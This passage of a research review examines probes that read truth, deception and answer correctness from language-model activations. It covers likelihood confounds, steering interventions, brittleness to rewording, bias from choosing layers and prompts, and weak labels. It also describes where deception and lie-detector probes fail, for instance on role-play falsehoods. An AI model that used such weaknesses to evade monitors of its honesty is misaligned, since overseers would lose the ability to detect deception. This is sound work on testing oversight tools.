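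In the conjunction dataset, each half of a sentence is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that both halves are true half the time. This balances the dataset, but the right baseline for a probe's accuracy is 79% rather than 50%, because a probe that detected only whether the second half is true would be right whenever that half is false (29% of cases) or both halves are true (50%). Only a score above 79% is evidence that the probe detects the truth of the whole sentence.

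### A probe trained on likelihood

Likelihood and truth are strongly correlated in the affirmative statements, with r = 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. In the negated versions, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89. Adding "not" reverses the truth value but often leaves the same ending most probable. For example, LLaMA-13B's top prediction after "China is not a country in" is "Asia". In the number comparisons, truth and likelihood are roughly uncorrelated. The model assigned a higher likelihood to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

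Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset, called "likely", in which likelihood varies and truth is irrelevant. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, such as the opening of a market report on knitwear. Each passage ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending and tested them on the true/false statements.

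These likelihood probes did well on translations, where likelihood correlates strongly with truth, but poorly on number comparisons. They did worse than chance on negated statements, where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements generally did better, so likelihood alone cannot explain their accuracy.

The control is imperfect because the probe reads the activation over the surprising token in the "likely" passages, whereas in "The city of Zagreb is in Japan." the surprise comes at "Japan" and the probe reads the full stop. This mismatch could cause some of the likelihood probe's errors. The correlations are stronger evidence, because a probe that detects only likelihood cannot classify both affirmative and negated translations well, but this argument applies only to probes that do well on both.

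Researchers who use these probes still treat likelihood as an open problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies them to models playing characters and lists as a limitation that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* extends the control to conversations in which likelihood and truth are reversed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a complementary requirement that a probe should not label text as true or false if the text has no truth value. The "likely" passages could also be used to test this.

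Models may also learn to represent truth separately from likelihood because doing so can help them predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes artificial training texts that each contain two factual claims, usually both correct but sometimes both random. A model can predict the second claim better if it uses the first to infer whether the text is reliable. Models trained on these texts developed a linear separation between true and false statements. The experiment shows how a truth direction could arise, but not that large models acquire theirs this way.

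### Training on opposite statements

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for each dataset and found that true and false statements separated clearly, but not always in the same direction. In LLaMA-13B, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly at right angles. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite, so a probe trained on one set would score false statements in the other above true ones.

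They considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features such as number size that match truth in particular datasets. It might represent the truth of each type of statement separately. Or it might have a general truth direction alongside other features whose correlation with truth changes between datasets. They favoured the last explanation and illustrated it with two directions, (1, 1) for truth and (−1, 1) for a feature that agrees with truth on cities and disagrees with it on negated cities. The difference between true and false statements is then

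- (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2) for cities
- (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0) for negated cities

These are at right angles although the truth direction is the same in both. This is the structure that Bürger and colleagues later measured with their general direction g and reversing direction r. If g and r are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the two datasets' directions is

(|g|² − |r|²) / (|g|² + |r|²)

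The cosine similarity between the directions for cities and negated cities is 0 when the truth vector g and the other feature's vector r are equally long, and −0.8 when r is three times as long. Results from LLaMA-2-13B fit this account. The two directions were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned, as they would be if the truth feature appeared later than the other one and became more prominent.

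In the number comparisons, the other feature could be whether the first number is bigger. This always matches the truth value of "x is larger than y" and is always the opposite of the truth value of "x is smaller than y". Training on both datasets therefore cancels relative size out of the difference of means, just as balanced polarities cancel r.

Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements and their opposites improved transfer to other datasets. With every probing method, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish–English translations with at least 92% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the probes didn't learn only relative size, which doesn't help in judging translations. They could still be detecting common belief instead of truth.

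### Adding a truth direction to the activations

To test whether the model uses such a direction, Marks and Tegmark gave it prompts like those in their activation-swapping experiment, with labelled translations followed by an unlabelled one. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the unlabelled statement, over seven layers. In a second experiment, they subtracted the direction from the activations for true statements.

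They measured the gap PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) between the model's output probabilities, and expressed the change as a normalised indirect effect. For false statements this is

NIE = (PD after adding the direction − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. An effect above 1 is an overshoot. The table gives the results from the 2023 version of the paper.

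| Training data and probe | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
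| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| "Likely" passages, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| "Likely" passages, mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The most effective intervention changed LLaMA-13B's average answer on true statements from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92% probability. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data increased the effect in every comparison. The interventions used statements about translation, so a direction learned from sentences about cities affected how the model judged a different subject, which probe accuracy alone could not have shown.

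Marks and Tegmark describe the effects of the likelihood probes as much smaller than those of the corresponding truth probes, but their table supports this only for logistic regression. The mass-mean likelihood direction achieved 0.61 and 0.68 from false to true, close to the 0.72 and 0.77 for cities. It also beat the logistic regression trained on cities in all four columns. The choice of test statements may explain this, because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the affirmative translations. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would better separate likelihood from truth.

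The comparison between probes also depends on how far each vector moves the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same score on the vector's own probe as the average true statement. If both averages come from the probe's training set, the mass-mean vector is the full difference δ between the averages. A logistic-regression vector at an angle φ to δ has length |δ| cos φ, so it is shorter, and at 60° it is half as long. Part of the mass-mean vector's advantage could therefore come from its greater length, and testing random vectors of the same length would show how much.

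*MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, replicated the main result. It obtained effects of 0.88 and 0.98 for the mass-mean direction trained on cities and negations, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the 2024 version of the original paper. Probe accuracies matched less closely, differing by up to 10.53 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

However, the result may not extend to other models and tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) intervened on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered questions. On average, directions specific to one domain shifted the model towards the correct answer by 0.05, whereas the direction common to all domains shifted it away by 0.07. A general direction can therefore predict truth well even when intervening along it does not shift the model towards correct answers.

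### Typos, word order and translation

In templated datasets, the test sentences are as tidy as the training sentences. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, investigated what happens when the same facts appear in unfamiliar wording. The group, from Meta's FAIR laboratory and the University of Zurich, used Azaria and Mitchell's true/false statements and question–answer pairs from three benchmarks: MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They altered the text in five ways:

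- one to five random character errors
- stray punctuation marks, at intervals of 25 down to 5 characters
- unusual word order, in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- machine translation into French or Spanish
- negation, with the label reversed

They measured unfamiliarity with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model gave the tokens an average probability of 1 in 10 (a geometric mean). To check this measure, they counted how often six-token sequences from the statements occurred in the public training data of the OLMo models. These counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity across 12 versions of the true/false dataset.

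Haller and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe and an MLP separately on each altered dataset. They also used P(True), in which they gave the model six examples, asked it whether a statement was correct, and used the probabilities of the two answers.

On Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true/false statements. The MLP's AUROC on the four original datasets ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. It fell as the text became less familiar, but Haller and colleagues show the lower values only in graphs and summarise them by the slope of AUROC against perplexity, where a more negative slope means a faster decline.

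| Model | MLP, true/false statements | P(True), true/false statements | MLP, MMLU | P(True), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
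| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the decline occurs in all model families and that the 70B model's representations are the least robust. The Gemma results hardly support the first claim, since their slopes are close to zero and some are positive. The ranking of models is also doubtful. The paper calls the slopes standardised, but they go outside the range of −1 to 1 that a fully standardised slope with one predictor must stay within, so they seem to depend on the scale of each model's perplexities. If typos raise one model's perplexity by 40 and another's by 120, the same fall in AUROC gives the first a slope three times as steep. Larger models usually have lower perplexities, which could make them look more fragile.

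Perplexity does not explain all of the decline in the probe's AUROC. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but relative to that rise it lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did. The probe was also no more robust on MMLU subjects with more familiar text. High-school world history had a perplexity of 8.5 and a slope of −2.04, compared with 19.3 and −0.20 for electrical engineering. However, the AUROC on electrical engineering started at only 0.64, so it had little room to fall, and the history questions were about 13 times as long.

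### Brittle probes or brittle knowledge

If a frozen probe's AUROC drops on paraphrases, the probe may depend on the original wording, or the model itself may no longer separate true from false. Testing a frozen probe does not show which explanation is correct. In an extreme example from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction fitted to TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases.

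Haller and colleagues argue that the model's knowledge is brittle, mainly because their refitted probes also failed, even though a probe trained on misspelt statements can learn any new direction that separates true from false in them. They also point out that P(True), which needs no probe, declined in most models. They then repeated the test on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form. The AUROC was higher on these questions but fell about as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 for the MLP compared with −0.53 on the full set, so the decline is not limited to facts the model never knew.

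Refitting is the right way to test this. The refitted probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, which suggests that the negation failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the probes and their training data. But Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original text and kept it for the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to make sense of a misspelt sentence, the information could appear in a later layer. They also tried only six layers per model, which for the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B included none between layer 28 and the last eight.

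The 70B model's results suggest that the probe is at least part of the problem. On the true/false statements, the model's MLP slope was four times as steep as its P(True) slope, and it was also steeper on the other three datasets. Both methods used the same model and perplexities, so the scale cannot explain the gap. If the model's own answers held up better than the probe, the model must have retained information that the probe missed. This argument does not apply to the two smaller Llama models in the table, where P(True) declined faster than the MLP.

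Some alterations may also have changed the facts. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1." has 35 characters, and five random errors have about a 13% chance of changing the "1". An error in a city's name might prevent the model from identifying the city, even if it has learned where the city is. Prompting the model to correct the text before judging it would test for this. If accuracy recovered, the model would have the relevant knowledge but have trouble reading the altered sentence.

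Results with milder changes are mixed. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers kept an AUROC of 0.926 on new questions whose answers began with phrases such as "In other words". This change leaves the answer intact, so it is a much easier test than typos or a new word order. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) paraphrased questions that models had answered correctly and found that even larger models answered many of them wrongly in at least one of several rewordings. This shows, without using probes, that outputs depend on wording. The models may still have the knowledge, because a model can fail to retrieve a fact under one wording and retrieve it under another.

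## Prompt templates, token positions and layer choice

Changing only the text around a statement can also change probe results. Most of the truth probes described so far read a bare statement at one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer, with and without an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct. Both the layer and the prompt affected the direction the probes learned.

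### Truth at different depths

Poulis and colleagues used two Llama and two Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted logistic regressions to activations at the final token, training on 70% of each dataset and testing on the rest. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, when the prompt contained only the statement.

| Task | Example | Where probes succeed |
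|---|---|---|
| City facts, their negations and pairs joined by "and" | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Counting over five or six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8 for five cities |
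| Arithmetic with one to three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Later layers than for city facts |

With two cities, the model can check two separate facts without counting. The AUROC dropped once the list had three cities. Poulis and colleagues leave a comparison with the model's own answers to future work, so the drop could mean that the model miscounts, or that it counts correctly but doesn't represent the result along a single direction.

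A layer where a probe does well on its own task can still be a bad choice. Probes trained on city facts were almost perfect from layer 8 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated city facts was close to 0. By the middle layers they classified both kinds of statement well. The general direction g and the reversing direction r of Bürger and colleagues explain this pattern. At layer 7, r accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 g accounted for more. If these shares are proportional to squared length, r is about twice as long as g at layer 7. In the worked example on negation, that ratio gave an AUROC of 0.03 on negated statements.

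A probe trained only on affirmative statements has no differences in polarity to learn from, so Poulis and colleagues' conclusion that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity can't be quite right. Such a probe more likely detects whatever r represents, such as the truth of the claim without "not".

Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues each chose a single layer by maximising a variance ratio,

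R = (|μ⁺ − μ|² + |μ⁻ − μ|²) / (V⁺ + V⁻)

where μ⁺, μ⁻ and μ are the average activations of the true, false and all statements, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the variances within the two classes. Poulis and colleagues found that R peaks at different layers for different tasks. It also has a blind spot on affirmative statements. There, the class averages differ along g + r, so a long r raises R as much as a long g does, and the rule can favour a layer where the probe will fail on negation. Layer choice might therefore explain some of the differences between models that Bao and colleagues attributed to capability.

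### Asking the model to judge the statement

For the second comparison, Poulis and colleagues wrote "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They also tried three other instructions, such as asking whether the statement was true or false. They compared the resulting probes' directions by cosine similarity.

Probes trained on bare statements had low cosine similarity to those trained with any of the instructions, but probes trained with differently worded instructions had high similarity to one another. The high similarity among the instruction probes makes it unlikely that the low similarity is due to noise, which is a real possibility when fitting 4,096 weights to about 1,100 activations.

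Poulis and colleagues then applied the frozen probes from bare statements to the prompts with the instruction. They plot the losses by layer:

- On arithmetic, the AUROC fell sharply in the layers where truth first becomes decodable from bare expressions. The gap narrowed in later layers.
- On simple city facts and their negations, the AUROC was low in a few layers and then recovered.
- On the other factual tasks, the losses resembled those on arithmetic.

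A change of direction only partly explains the arithmetic results. Even probes trained on prompts with the instruction improved only gradually across layers and peaked in the final ones. The middle layers contained less information that any probe could detect.

A probe can also transfer well despite low cosine similarity. Suppose the averages of the true and false statements are ten standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in every direction. A frozen probe whose cosine similarity to the line between the averages is 0.3 separates them by three standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.98. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.66, while a probe along the line has 0.92. This may be why transfer recovered on simple facts, where truth is prominent.

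### Instruction or token position

The two prompts differ in the instruction and also in the token the probe reads, which is the full stop in the bare statement and the colon after "Answer" in the longer prompt. Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to find out which difference matters.

| Change to the prompt with the instruction | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| End with "Answer." instead of "Answer:" | Almost unchanged |
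| Remove "Answer:" but keep the instruction | Close to the direction for bare statements |
| Replace the instruction with a nonsense sentence or "Read the following sentence" | Still far from the direction for bare statements in most layers, but less so |

Removing "Answer:" is the most informative control. The activation over the statement's full stop is the same with or without "Answer:", because later tokens cannot affect it. The instruction therefore hardly changes the truth direction at the end of the statement. Most of the difference arises between that position and the one just before the model's answer. A probe at the later position may detect the answer the model is about to give rather than the truth of the statement.

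The instruction still has some effect of its own. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on arithmetic classified simple city facts almost perfectly with the instruction but did much worse on bare statements. The nonsense sentence and the request to read did not produce this improvement, even though both prompts ended in "Answer:". The benefit depends on the model. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly helped probes trained on counting tasks classify simple facts.

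### Adding a passage before the statement

Many applications put a document in front of the statement. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how this changes activations in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told the model to support or refute each statement, once with a relevant passage and once without. They subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, then calculated the angle between the vector with the passage and the vector without it.

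In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle was near 90° in early layers, began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it was smallest between layers 20 and 25. The angle never fell to zero, and it was larger for passages that contradicted what the model had learned than for passages that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, the angle was 13° to 22° larger for contradicting passages than for irrelevant or meaningless text.

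However, these angles do not depend on which statements are true. Relabelling a true statement as false reverses both of its vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so Adarsh and colleagues would have obtained the same angles with random labels. They measured how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement. They could have isolated truth by averaging the vectors over equal numbers of true and false statements before calculating the angle, which would have cancelled out the difference between supporting and refuting.

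### Prompts used to create the labels

Some deception probes depend on the prompt even more directly, because the prompt provides the labels. The model receives the same factual sentence after a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to be either honest or deceptive, and the probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes and used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each design choice contributed to the differences in AUROC.

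| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual sentences used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens included | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The results for two very different models agree closely, which is good evidence that the prompt pair matters a great deal for this kind of probe. Changing the prompt pair here changes what the probe learns to distinguish, so the figure does not apply to truth probes trained on labelled statements, where the label stays the same when the template changes.

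The percentages also depend on the range of options tested. On Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 out of 42. They deliberately varied the prompts, generating 57 pairs that covered 16 types of deception, many phrasings and several controls unrelated to deception. If a wider range of layers had produced ten times as much variance, layers would have accounted for 22% of the total and prompts for 57%. The small share for layers therefore does not show that layer choice is unimportant.

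### How picking the best layer inflates a score

Researchers often test a probe at every layer and report the best result. This inflates the score if they choose the layer using the same data they use to calculate the reported score. Suppose a probe guesses at random on 100 balanced test items. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the accuracies at 32 layers were independent, the best layer would therefore score about 60% on average without containing any information about truth.

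Real layers are not independent, because each one builds on the layer below and their probes tend to make the same errors. If the accuracies of any two layers have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table gives the average accuracy (%) of the best of 32 layers when all are at chance.

| Test items | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 53.3 |
| 400 | 55.2 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
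| 1,600 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 50.8 |

The bias is even smaller when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because that layer would score highest on almost any test set. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, reported the best of five layers but averaged over 6,084 statements. With that many statements, choosing among five equally good layers would add less than one percentage point to their result, far less than the 12-point gap they found between the middle and last layers of Llama-2-7B.

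Searching over other options adds to the bias. With 32 layers, five token positions and four prompts, there are 640 possible probes. If each one guessed independently at random, the best would average about 65% accuracy on 100 items. Natarajan and colleagues' results may include this bias. Their default prompt pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and a pair chosen on separate validation data reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset by its score on that same dataset gave 0.797, which they present as a ceiling. Some of that last gain probably reflects a good match between prompt and type of deception, and some of it comes from choosing and scoring the pairs on the same data.

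### Choosing the layer on separate data

The usual remedy is to divide the data into three parts. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (*Legible Failures*, 2026) did this for a probe that recovers which of several tasks a prompt had assigned to a person or object. Each run had 600 trials. They fitted a probe at every layer on the first 200 and chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the next 200. They then refitted the probe at that layer on those 400 trials and reported its accuracy on the last 200. The chosen layer varied between random seeds for 10 of the 16 models, so a single run would have been misleading about where the information is located.

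Another remedy is to choose the best layer for the chance baseline too. Researchers can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search over layers, and record the best score, many times over. The best score with the real labels should exceed nearly all of the best scores with shuffled labels.

Choosing the layer on separate validation data removes the bias from chance, but not a confound that those data share with the training data. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* held out part of each probe's training data on Llama 3.3 70B and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. This procedure selected layer 4 for one deception probe, which was trained with honest and dishonest instructions. The instruction alone determines the label in those data, so a probe can score very well at a layer that only encodes which instruction was given.

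In the test set, the model gave true answers as an ordinary assistant and false ones while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The probe's AUROC was 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22, which the researchers had chosen using a different role-play dataset. Validation data that resemble the intended use can therefore matter more than careful splitting.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the advantage of layer 22 over layer 4 apparently came from detecting differences between the prompts. When the true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the probe did no better than chance at either layer, with an AUROC of 0.472 at layer 4 and 0.438 at layer 22. Another probe, built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", had an AUROC of 0.470 at layer 5 and 0.196 at layer 36 on the role-play answers, so at the later layer it ranked most pairs backwards.

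Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found similar problems with a probe for a different property. The probe was meant to detect when Qwen2.5-7B, while splitting a biography into separate claims, replaced a year in the text with one it had memorized. Yen trained it on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages altered to contradict well-known facts, and tested it on 108 claims with the memorized year and 62 with the year from the text. The AUROC was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. Choosing the layer by held-out accuracy or by the variance ratio gave layer 20, where the AUROC was only 0.63.

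Even an AUROC of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the middle 95% of random directions at layer 28 had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only layer 28 beat random directions, and no layer did when Yen drew the random directions to match how the claims' activations vary. The scores hardly changed when the model generated the claims again, but this doesn't show that the probe works, because a random direction also scores about the same each time at a given layer.

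### Paired examples and a duplicated token

Yen also reports two processing errors, the first in how paired examples were split. NQ-Swap supplies each question in two versions, one with a passage that conflicts with the known answer and one with a passage that doesn't. Yen's original code assigned the versions to training and test sets independently, and held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both versions of a question in the same set raised it to 0.56.

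The score is low because many test items have a near-copy with the opposite label in the training set. In a random 80/20 split, about 80% of test items have their partner in training. A probe that memorized each question's label would get all of those wrong and about half of the rest right, for an accuracy of about 10%.

Truth datasets often contain several statements about the same city or question. With Marks and Tegmark's paired city statements, a random split can put "The city of Zagreb is in Croatia" in the training set and "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" in the test set. Memorising cities would then lower the probe's score, because the two statements have opposite labels. Memorising would raise the score if the split separated paraphrases, which have the same label. Keeping all statements about a city or question in the same set avoids both errors.

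The second error was a duplicated start-of-text token. Chat templates, which format messages for a model, often insert this token, and the tokeniser may add another if it then processes the formatted text with its default settings. With the token duplicated, Yen's probe on Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.534 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.59), which is indistinguishable from chance. Correcting the error changed the AUROC, but also the selected layer and the number of positive examples. Yen does not interpret the corrected result because there were no random directions to compare it with. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure was due to the extra token, but inspecting the token sequence before recording activations would have revealed the duplicate.

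## Correctness probes compared with text-only baselines and output probabilities

Most of the probes discussed so far classify statements that researchers wrote. A correctness probe classifies answers that the model generated. These answers carry clues to their correctness that curated statements lack. A wrong answer may be unfinished, the question may be of a kind the model usually gets wrong, or the model may have given the answer a low probability. To show that a model's activations contain information about correctness that its output lacks, a correctness probe has to outperform classifiers that use only these clues.

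### The claim that models know more than they show

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict which answers were correct. The probes worked best on the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares the AUROC of the probes with that of scores calculated from the output probabilities and of P(True), the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct. For both kinds of score, it shows the best variant tested.

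| Model and dataset | Output scores | P(True) | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

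Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the right answer internally and still generate a wrong one. The probe beats the output scores in every row, but none of the baselines is a classifier that uses only the text. This matters because the probes in the fourth column use activations from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so they probably detect how likely the model is to answer such a question correctly. On WinoBias, a test of what pronouns refer to, that signal accounts for most of the probe's advantage.

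Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed question difficulty from the comparison. They paired each correct answer a to a question q with each incorrect answer ã, and defined the model's knowledge under a scoring method S as

K = the share of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, ã)

K compares only answers to the same question, so a scoring method can't raise its K by recognising hard questions. A method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it can also use activations. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external one.

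The researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was not among them. A linear probe had a higher average K than all three external methods for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated the reference answer.

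One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma strongly favoured "BMW". The six candidate answers formed eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight.

P(True) failed on one of those pairs because it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980, and K counts a tie as a failure. The difference between the output scores for "True" and "False" might have separated them. This is a weakness of the 40% figure, because the definition requires the probe to beat every external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three.

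The probe may also have learned partly to recognise odd-looking answers. Its correct training examples were the model's most likely answers, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes the output more random. A classifier trained on the text of the same answers would show how much this matters.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers improved accuracy modestly, to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer and 21.2% for ordinary generation.

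### Ten features of the visible answer

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had language models write the conclusion that follows from a list of premises. They tested a text-only baseline that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The table gives the AUROC of each classifier in transfer tests.

| Correctness labels | Ten text features | Probe on activations |
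|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judged by two language models, strict | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judged by two language models, lenient | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The last two rows are for a 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the activations to the text features did not improve the predictions. Villuri and colleagues say this is because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. For probes that read the activations before the answer, they used a baseline of four difficulty features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, and this baseline beat every probe in transfer tests.

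They say that text features and heuristic labels reproduce published probing results, but they show this only for their own logic task. On TriviaQA, a wrong name looks much like a right one, so length and completeness would probably predict correctness less well. The experiment shows that a probe's score on generated answers needs a text-only baseline, but it doesn't show that the baseline would outperform the probe on every task.

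### How automatic labels create an apparent signal

A keyword label marks an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. Because the label is a function of the text, and activations carry a lot of information about the text, a probe can predict the label without any information about truth. Testing the probe on new questions does not reveal this problem, because the same rule labels those answers too.

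When Villuri and colleagues replaced keyword labels with strict judgements, the share of answers labelled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. At least 65% of the answers with a positive keyword label were therefore not strictly correct. The text features outperformed the probe by a wider margin with the strict labels, so inaccurate labels and missing baselines are separate problems.

Many studies of hallucination detection use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Let P be that sequence's share of the answer and R its share of the reference. The score is usually

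F = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the F-score is 0.29. If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings" and the model writes "the Battle of Marathon", the F-score is 0.75. A threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would therefore reject the correct Hartford answer and accept the incorrect Marathon one. A probe that detected only answer length would predict some of these labels well.

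Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that earlier detector studies used both thresholds. They collected human labels for 900 answers from three models and compared them with labels from word overlap, a textual-inference model and seven language-model judges. Two human annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Every automatic method agreed substantially less well with the human labels.

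Much of the disagreement comes from correct answers with an extra detail. If the detail is true but missing from the short reference, many automatic methods count the whole answer as a hallucination. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when judges were instructed to assess whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it.

Published probing studies differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Orgad and colleagues used automatic heuristics for all but one of their ten datasets. Gekhman and colleagues used a language-model judge and checked it by hand. They estimated that an exact-match rule would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, while the judge missed none. Between 91% and 100% of the answers the judge accepted were correct.

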